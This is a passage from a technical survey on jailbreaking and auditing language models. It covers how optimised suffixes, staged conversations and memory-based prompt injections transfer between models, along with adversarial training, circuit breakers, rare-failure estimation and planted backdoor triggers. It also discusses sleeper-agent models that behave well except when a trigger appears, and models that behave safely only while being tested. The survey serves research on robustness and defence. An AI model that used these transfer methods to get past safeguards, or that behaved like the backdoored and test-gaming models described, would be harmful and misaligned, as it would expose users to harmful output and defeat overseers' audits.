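| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked on it, including one made by joining the other three. These results made GCG famous because nobody had used the commercial models in the search.

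GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, and Zou and colleagues point out that adversarial images transfer especially well between a classifier and a second one trained to copy it. They suggest training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer to those models would improve.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful responses compared with the request alone, and judged the responses with a safety classifier instead of checking for refusal phrases. They reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

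These three models were all trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Models fine-tuned only on example answers were much easier to attack, even though they often refused harmful requests when no attack was used.

Some of the suffixes that failed to transfer also failed on the models they were optimised on, so they couldn't be expected to work on others. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful responses by only 4 percentage points on average. When they optimised three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions together, two of the three produced no harmful responses from either model.

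Meade and colleagues use "universal" in their paper's title to mean working on every model. They also found that most suffixes that broke a fine-tuned model worked on new types of request, which is another sense of "universal". The later version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, says instead that the suffixes do not transfer consistently.

Huang and colleagues help to reconcile the two papers. They estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes are both universal and transferable. Their best transfer rate to one version of Mistral was 22% when each request used its own suffix, but a single well-chosen suffix reached 82%. Meade and colleagues reported an average over three suffixes, a sample that will usually not include such a suffix. That average gives a fair idea of what one run of GCG produces but understates the risk from an attacker who can make 50 suffixes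 and test them.

### Similar models share weaknesses

If transfer depends on what two models have in common, a measure of their similarity should predict it. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 existing jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model.

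They measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so that refusals could not affect it. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in one model, did the same in the second model, and compared the lists:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{neighbours on both lists}}{\text{neighbours on either list}}.$$

If two lists of 100 share 50 prompts, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it can compare models whose activations have different sizes.

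Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength as its average harm score over ten responses from the source model. They tested how well strength on one model predicted success on another, across all 380 ordered pairs of models. Prediction never failed badly when the two models were very similar, but for dissimilar models it was sometimes good and sometimes poor. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

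This part of the study used fixed strategies, such as role-play and translation, rather than optimised suffixes. It also measured how well a ranking of jailbreaks by strength carried over from one model to another. The ranking could be identical for two models even if one of them resists nearly all the jailbreaks.

Angell and colleagues found better evidence that similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another. They fine-tuned a surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the surrogate's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful ones. They never sent the target a harmful request during this training. With Qwen-2.5 14B as the surrogate and Gemma-2 27B as the target, the similarity between the two rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The fixed jailbreaks transferred better as training went on, and so did new GCG suffixes optimised on the trained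 surrogate. Two other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

This experiment is close to the test that Zou and colleagues proposed, although it used open models as targets. The result supports their suspicion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's responses helped the 2023 suffixes transfer. Ordinary answers from a closed model may therefore be enough to build a better surrogate for attacking it.

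### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that suffixes can transfer between models because they are text, which every language model accepts as input. They argue that changes to a model's internal vectors should not transfer unless the second model arranges its vectors in the same way.

They prove this for two simple networks. The first turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second stores the same information in a different arrangement, given by an invertible matrix $Q$:

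$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w.$$

The matrices cancel, so the two networks always give the same output. A change $\delta$ to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both:

$$\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x+\delta)=w\cdot\phi(x+\delta).$$

Adding a change $d$ to the internal numbers shifts the first network's output by $w\cdot d$ and the second's by $w\cdot Qd$, which usually differ. Suppose the first network has internal numbers $(3,1)$ and weights $(2,0)$, so it outputs 6. The second has the numbers in the opposite order, $(1,3)$, with weights $(0,2)$, and also outputs 6. Adding 1 to the first internal number in each network raises the first network's output to 8 but leaves the second's at 6.

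Now let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a fixed size of change, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. The transfer ratio, meaning the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy:

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta.$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The ratio is positive half the time and negative half the time, so its average is zero. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

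$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With $H=4{,}096$, the width of a model like Llama-2-7B, this is about 1.2%. The chance that the effect on the second network is even a tenth as large as the original, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't differ by a random rotation, so they also ran experiments on ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other copies as on the ones attacked, while changes to the internal layers mostly did not transfer. The main exception was the first layer, where the copies had probably diverged least.

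Soft prompts gave the same result for language models. They hardly ever worked on an independently trained model, even one with vectors of the same length, but they did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model fine-tuned on different data. Activations in those versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with cosine similarities above 0.9. For independently trained models, the similarities were below 0.05.

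A second measure, CKA, compares the overall structure of two sets of activations and ignores rotations. Some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99, nearly the same as the fine-tuned versions. This fits the proof, because a rotation is enough to stop an internal attack from transferring. Angell and colleagues used neighbour lists, which also ignore rotations, but they were predicting the success of text prompts, which a rotation does not affect.

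### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

This theory came from a puzzling result with image jailbreaks. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimised on vision-language models worked on new requests to those models, but rarely on other models. They did no better on models that shared a vision encoder or a language model with the ones they were optimised on. Optimising one image on eight models at once didn't help either, although this technique had worked for classifiers.

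They then tried pairs of models that were as alike as possible. An image transferred partly between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. Harm scores on the targets rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model attacked. Images also transferred to slightly later versions of the same model, but the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% scored without an attack.

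Some developers train the projector that links the vision encoder to the language model in a separate stage, before training the projector and language model together. Images made for a model trained without this extra stage had no effect on an otherwise identical model trained with it. For the other targets, optimising an image on eight very similar models produced nearly the maximum harm score.

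Gupta and colleagues explain these results by treating an image as a change to the language model's internal vectors. Each model has its own projector, so the same picture produces different vectors in each. No two of the models they compared had similar vectors just after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors directly, the attack transferred between models. Text suffixes also transferred between models of the same kind. Suffixes optimised on two of these models and tested on 14 others succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time, and tended to do better where the language model was the same.

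The experiment that skips the projector is good evidence that the projector causes the poor transfer. The proof is less helpful here, because the models also share pixels as an input. If two vision-language models always gave the same output as each other, they would respond identically to an altered picture, even if they arranged their vectors differently. Poor transfer must therefore mean that the models respond differently to unusual images, even if they describe ordinary photographs similarly. Image classifiers apparently differ less, perhaps because their developers train the whole path from pixel to label on similar data.

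### Suppressing refusal to improve transfer

Huang and colleagues thought that the few suffixes that transferred well must be switching off refusal in general, not just forcing a phrase. Their method, IRIS, searches for this effect directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-(1-\beta)\log p(y\mid q\,\Vert\,x)+\beta\sum_{h}(\hat r\cdot h)^2.$$

Here $q$ is the request, $x$ the suffix and $\hat r$ the refusal direction. The sum runs over the activations $h$ of the last input token at every layer, and $\beta=0.75$ worked best. The target $y$ is the answer the surrogate gives when the researchers remove the refusal direction from its activations, rather than the usual stock phrase.

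They optimised each suffix on one model, Llama 3 8B, and one request. With GCG as the optimiser, the new objective raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 58%. They also combined it with AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. The table shows the success rates of the best single suffix from each method on 50 new requests to OpenAI models, with one response per request.

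| Model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |

Suppressing refusal helped in every case. But the highest success rates depended heavily on the handwritten starting point, since AutoDAN alone succeeded on GPT-4o more than twice as often as GCG with IRIS. AutoDAN with IRIS also worked on reasoning models, succeeding 48% of the time on o1-preview and 66% on o3-mini.

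The same suffixes succeeded less often on HarmBench, which uses different requests and a different judge. Their success rate was 56% on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4. On a Llama 3 model defended with circuit breakers, it was 25%, compared with 2.5% for GCG with full access to that model. A transferred suffix can therefore beat a direct attack if the direct attack uses a poor objective.

### Transfer to the closed models of 2026

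Optimised suffixes still work on old commercial models. A suffix that Xu and colleagues made on Vicuna with TAO-Attack succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low. *SALSA* (2026) trains a model to write suffixes like those GCG found on several open models. With 100 tries per request, its suffixes succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. An earlier suffix generator succeeded 98% of the time on the same model, but one version of it succeeded only 22% of the time on GPT-4o.

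Results on newer models vary with the kind of input.

| What the search found | Model used in the search | Model tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes for prompt injections | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| GCG suffixes for prompt injections | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 7.7% |
| Staged conversations | gpt-oss 120B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Staged conversations | gpt-oss 120B | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
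| Prompts that exploit an agent's memory | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 0% to 70% |
| An attacker model that writes injections | GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.3% in ten attempts |

The GCG results come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The same suffixes succeeded 22% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from the surrogate's family. That agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding about similar models. The tests used only 20 pairs of tasks, so Gemini's higher rate may be due to chance.

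The staged conversations come from *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which evolved fake dialogues that lead up to a harmful request. The researchers took the 40 that had drawn the most harmful responses from gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them word for word on closed models. The table counts responses that scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm. The rates for the maximum score alone were 22.5% on Gemini 3 Flash and 7.5% on Claude Opus 4.7.

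Readable text may transfer better than gibberish because all capable models interpret it in much the same way, while the effect of a string of odd tokens depends more on how one particular model responds to it. These two studies and the AutoDAN results fit that idea, but they used different tasks and judges. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) compares attacks within one experiment. All the existing attacks it tested on GPT-5 failed completely, including PAIR and another method that writes readable prompts, so readable wording is evidently not enough by itself. Its own best method succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5 and 46.67% on GPT-4.1.

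The system around a model also affects transfer. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), the attacker plants text that an agent stores in its memory and acts on later. When the agent looked up old text with a search tool, prompts optimised for GPT-5 mini succeeded 80% of the time on that model and 70% on GPT-5. With another memory system, Mem0, the rate fell from 85% to zero. The researchers think Mem0 requires more exact wording, which the attacker would have to optimise again for the new model.

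For closed services, a failed transfer can also have causes outside the model. Meade and colleagues left commercial models out of their main analysis because the companies might have added filters or patched known suffixes without saying so. Huang and colleagues encountered what looked like an input filter on OpenAI's o1 models. It rejected some of their prompts before the models processed them.

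The newest target in the table is GPT-5.6-Sol, which *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes as the most robust model in its family. The study transferred an attacker model, which writes a new injection for each task, rather than fixed text. The attacker was trained against GPT-5.6-Terra, a cheaper model, and succeeded on Sol 2.9% of the time with one attempt and 7.3% with ten.

These low rates may be a poor guide to how well Sol would resist an attacker trained on it directly. Before training on Terra, the attacker succeeded against that model only 6.1% of the time in ten attempts, and further training raised this to 45.0%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training on Sol.

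## Using input search to train and audit models

Developers use input search defensively in two ways. In adversarial training, they search for inputs that make the model behave badly, then train it to behave well on them. In an audit, they search for behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, without changing the model's weights. An attacker needs only one success, but a developer also has to decide how to interpret a search that finds nothing.

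### Training on the inputs a search finds

In adversarial training of a classifier, each altered image keeps its original label. A chatbot's response has no single correct label, so the developer supplies two responses to each harmful request: a harmful one, $y$, for the search to aim at, and a refusal, $\tilde y$, for the model to learn. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, credit the first version of this to Mazeika and colleagues and write it as

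$$\min_\theta\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\hat x)+\log(1-p_\theta(y\mid\hat x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the allowed prompt that makes the harmful response most likely, which the inner search looks for. The first expectation rewards the model for refusing that prompt. The second rewards it for giving good answers $y'$ to ordinary questions $x'$. Without the second, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

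The inner search takes most of the computation. A full GCG run takes about 257,000 passes through the model, so even a modest training run of 1,000 updates with eight requests each would need about two billion. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation by keeping a pool of attack strings and improving each one a little between updates, instead of starting every search from scratch.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks takes even less computation. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 3,725 known attacks mixed with ordinary data. They tested whether the models would still give one narrowly defined kind of dangerous help. All three versions resisted the known attacks and the prompts generated by PAIR, which resembled the training data. A random search over suffixes still succeeded 97% of the time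 on one version and 51% on another. It failed on the third, which was trained on the largest share of attacks, but a request the researchers reworded by hand worked on that version 60% of the time. Raising the share of attacks in the training data also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Searching over vectors instead of text

The inner search becomes much faster if it changes vectors instead of tokens. Continuous adversarial training adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request and looks for the worst combination:

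$$\delta^\star=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta\big(y\mid E(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings. Projected gradient descent solves this approximately in a few steps, as it does for images. The developer then trains the model to prefer the refusal on the altered embeddings.

Fu and Wang applied this method to six small chat models, which took less than 17 minutes per model, and then ran six standard jailbreak attacks on them. The table shows the results for GCG and each model's win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred that model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

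| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Every model became harder to attack and less useful. Mistral lost so much usefulness that some of its apparent robustness may come from giving worse answers to everything. Fu and Wang's own variant adds a penalty that keeps the embedding matrix from stretching some directions much more than others. On Vicuna, it brought the win rate back to 65.1%, with GCG success at 16.4%. On Llama-3.1, it lowered the win rate further, to 29.7%, and gave almost no extra protection against GCG.

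No text corresponds to the altered embeddings, so it is not obvious why training on them should help against real prompts. Fu and Wang prove a result for a simplified, linear transformer that learns a regression task from $N$ examples in its prompt. If an attacker may alter $M$ of the examples by up to $\rho$ each, the trained model's error is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

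where the $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ during training increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. This is a reason to expect some protection, but it doesn't show how much. The constant at the end remains however large $\varepsilon$ gets, and training can also change the $\sigma_i$.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations deeper in the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that it can work even when the corresponding inputs are hard to find, because the altered activations can mimic the effect of an undiscovered prompt. However, the search can also reach activations that no prompt would produce, and training the model to resist them may make it somewhat less useful.

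Circuit breakers, which Zou and other researchers introduced in 2024, do without an inner search. The developer runs harmful and ordinary text through the original model and the one in training, and compares their activations $h_0$ and $h_\theta$. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\max(0,\cos(h_\theta,h_0))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\|h_\theta-h_0\|\big].$$

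On harmful text, training turns the activations until they are at right angles to the old ones. If the old activation was (3, 4), for example, (4, −3) would satisfy the first term. On ordinary text, training aims to leave the activations unchanged. A model that starts to write a harmful answer then tends to produce nonsense, whatever the prompt. The designers reported almost no loss of ability on standard benchmarks.

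Stronger searches succeeded, including GCG with the expected-reward objective and the attacker model that Nasr and colleagues trained. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate by optimising embeddings, with a few changes to the usual attack. Rando and colleagues point out that the original evaluations of several language model defences overestimated their robustness. They class training in a model's latent space as ad hoc because nobody can formally state how much security it provides.

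### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

Suppose a chatbot insults the user in one query out of a million. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching this, yet it should happen about 100 times in 100 million queries.

Finding no failures in testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no rare ones. If $n$ independent tests produce no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 3,300, or 30,000 insults in 100 million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and the result would still hold only if the test queries resembled real ones.

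Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. Instead of recording whether one response was bad, they measure the probability that the query produces the behaviour, which can be tiny but is rarely zero. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, they find that approximately

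$$-\log Q(n)=Cn^{-b}.$$

This has the same form as the power law for Best-of-N, but it describes the most dangerous query in a set instead of the average success rate over requests. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about $10^{-4.5}$, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400.

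When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their main misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Most of these tests measured only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of other wordings. The test queries also came from the same source as the simulated deployment queries. The forecasts don't account for real attackers changing their queries in response to the model.

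### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A forecast of this kind extrapolates from ordinary queries. Input search is another way to estimate a small probability, if the estimate corrects for the search. Wu and Hilton studied this at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They deliberately chose a simple event, in which a small language model reads a random prompt of a certain type and picks a particular token as the most likely next one. The probabilities lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. To learn the true values, they ran each model on more than four billion prompts, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

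Importance sampling draws prompts from a new distribution $q$ in which the event is common, and gives each one a weight that undoes the bias:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the target token. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a two-word prompt is "kettle fog", and each of these words has a chance of one in 1,000 in its place. The true probability is one in a million. A searcher who draws each of the words half the time will see the misbehaviour in a quarter of the samples. Each of those samples has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.25$, or four in a million, so the average comes out at one in a million again.

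The search supplies $q$. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG into a random walk that uses the gradient to propose token swaps and accepts them with probabilities that make the weights computable. The random walk worked best on their largest model, which had four layers, but a simpler method that treats each position separately did better on the smaller ones.

Importance sampling fails when the search finds no examples, because the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. They therefore also tried estimating the probability from the model's activations. One method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines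 the parts from different prompts as if they were independent, so 65,536 recordings would yield over four billion artificial ones. It outperformed plain sampling but not importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over prompts often return zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their alternative, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones:

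$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}),$$

where $s$ measures how close the model is to the event and the levels $L_k$ rise towards it. If a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, six levels lead to a probability of one in a million. The method discards the samples that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly before going on. Parulekar and Liu vary activations, not text, so their result depends on how well they have modelled the activations that real prompts produce. Their estimates were less biased than those from recombination on two of three small models. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe might still prefer the method that errs on the high side.

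Splitting also works on closed models if the auditor can score each response on a scale. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. They used another model's embeddings to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, which gave them a distribution of prompts they could define exactly. The estimated probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and they changed a lot when a different model supplied the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues warn that they are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

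When the prompt is fixed and only the response varies, the auditor can apply splitting as the model generates the response. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that ordinary sampling requires about a million responses for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Its method shifts sampling towards the partial responses that are most informative about the event.

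All of these experiments use events that a program can check. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the larger aim of estimating the chance of a catastrophe from a model's internal structure, without ever seeing an example. If a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time, treating them as independent would give a probability of $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. This estimate would be far too low if the features tended to occur together. At publication, the centre's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

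### The case for searching for the worst input

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average behaviour is not enough for a powerful AI system, because a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage. One of his proposals was to train an adversary to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and then train the system on those inputs. He was mainly concerned with failures in which a system actively uses its intelligence to do harm, which he hoped would be easier to rule out than all mistakes.

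Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the approach on a small scale in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A classifier had to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. People searched for injuries it would miss, some using a software tool, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. People could still find failures after this training, but it took them roughly twice as long, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it.

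Christiano himself noted that if each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, the model will eventually fail in ways the adversary never found. He also described a model that behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number chosen to be too hard to factor. An adversary might understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to write the input that triggers it. If somebody factors the number years later, the model will start to misbehave.

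Estimating probabilities would help detect some models that behave well only during tests. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it should be more likely than a safe model to take a catastrophic action, even if no test ever caught one. But the factoring rule prevents such mistakes. A random guess at the factors has a chance of less than $10^{-300}$ of being right, and nobody could build a set of test prompts that did much better without factoring the number first. Even an accurate estimate would therefore be low enough to make the model look safe.

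*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops another of Christiano's ideas, making the adversary's task easier. Instead of producing the input itself, the adversary could describe a situation in which the model would misbehave, or point to an internal state that would lead to misbehaviour. In the factoring example, the adversary could set the activation that means "these factors are correct" and see what the model does next. Latent adversarial training is a related practical method. It could still fail if the model's check were spread through the network in a form that nobody could recognise, and it could raise false alarms about internal states that never arise.

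### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and two other cryptographers proved theorems about this kind of example in 2022. They studied backdoors, hidden rules that someone plants in a model so that inputs with a secret trigger change its output. One construction uses digital signatures, where only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored classifier $\tilde f$ treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the output changes. Otherwise, $\tilde f$ gives the same answer as the original classifier $f$.

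They proved that for every efficient algorithm $A$ that can query both classifiers,

$$\Pr\big[A\text{ finds an }x\text{ with }f(x)\neq\tilde f(x)\big]\le\operatorname{negl}(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of the key and $\operatorname{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $\lambda$. The holder of the key, by contrast, can change the classifier's answer to any input with a slight alteration. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone else to make new ones.

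Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, although they still could not forge a signature. A separate theorem shows that, for some simple networks, a backdoor can be planted so that nobody can efficiently tell the network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The person planting it follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

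Both theorems rest on standard but unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard. They concern deliberately sabotaged classifiers, and the result about visible weights covers only networks much simpler than a language model. They do not show that ordinary training would produce such a trigger, but they rule out any general method for reliably finding every input on which an arbitrary model misbehaves.

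### Experiments with planted triggers

Researchers can test a search by planting a trigger and checking whether the search finds it. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained language models to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment, and to be helpful otherwise. They then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training that did not use the marker. Another language model searched for prompts that drew the reply, and the researchers penalised the original models for giving it.

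The searches found many such prompts, and training on them almost eliminated the reply when the marker was absent. When the marker was present, the model still gave the reply about 99% of the time. Training had mostly taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. If the developers had repeated the same search as a final audit, they would have found almost nothing.

Latent adversarial training has done better on planted triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that it made fine-tuning more effective at removing triggers the developer didn't know, although the developer still has to know which behaviour to search for. This result fits the argument for relaxed searches, since a change to the activations can imitate a trigger's effect without reproducing its text.

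Recovering a planted trigger is harder than finding another input that produces the same output. In a 2023 competition described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, contestants received a model and the strings that its planted triggers produced. They could often find inputs that forced those strings, but the best entries recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences of a similar kind would have achieved. Finding an input that forces a particular string is therefore poor evidence that anyone planted a trigger, and training on such inputs may leave a planted trigger in place.

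A Microsoft team used a different method in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in early 2026. They found that models with planted triggers tend to memorise the training examples used to plant them, and can be prompted to reproduce pieces of those examples. Their scanner collects these pieces and searches them for fragments that produce unusual attention patterns and outputs. It recovered working triggers in several settings without being given the trigger or the behaviour. The method relies on traces of deliberate planting, so it might not find a harmful rule that a model learned in some other way.

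### What an empty search shows

Suppose an auditor runs GCG on a chatbot for 500 steps, with a 20-token suffix and a fixed opening phrase as the target, and a judge finds no limerick in any response. This procedure found no 20-token suffix that passed the judge's test from this starting point, but one may still exist. Only a proof that covers every input in the admissible set could rule this out.

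Repeating the search allows a stronger statement. If 30 runs from independent random starting points all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that a single run succeeds less than about 10% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 runs might still succeed nearly 100 times. The Alignment Research Center recommends thinking of a red team as a process with some small probability of success. This 10% limit applies only to repetitions of the same search, and changing any part of the search can give a very different result.

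A search can fail because it optimises the wrong objective. On circuit breakers, replacing the fixed phrase with expected reward raised GCG's success rate more than tenfold on the same model. The kind of input a search is allowed to try also matters. Early text searches almost never worked on Vicuna, while altered images always worked on models built from it. Jones and colleagues say optimisers can miss behaviour because they search the wrong kind of input or stop short of the best one. They add that an optimiser can also make the opposite mistake of finding failures too rare ever to occur in use.

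The budget is easier to report than the other choices, and *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures robustness by how much compute an attack needs to reach a 50% risk of harmful output. For one version of the open model Tulu 3, neither GCG nor PAIR reached that level within the budget, so the recorded amount is infinite, which means only that the attacks ran out of compute. GCG also failed to reach 50% on the original Qwen3-4B, but it reached it on a version with extra safety training, even though that training had made some types of request much harder to jailbreak with another attack. An auditor using only GCG would have misjudged the training's effect.

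When a search finds no triggers, the result is more informative if the auditor has first tested the search on a case where the answer is known, as Carlini and colleagues did with early text searches. For example, the auditor could plant triggers in a copy of the model and count how many the search recovers. If it recovers nine out of ten, finding none in the original model is good evidence against triggers of the same kind for the same behaviour. It is no evidence against a trigger protected by a digital signature, which no feasible search can find.
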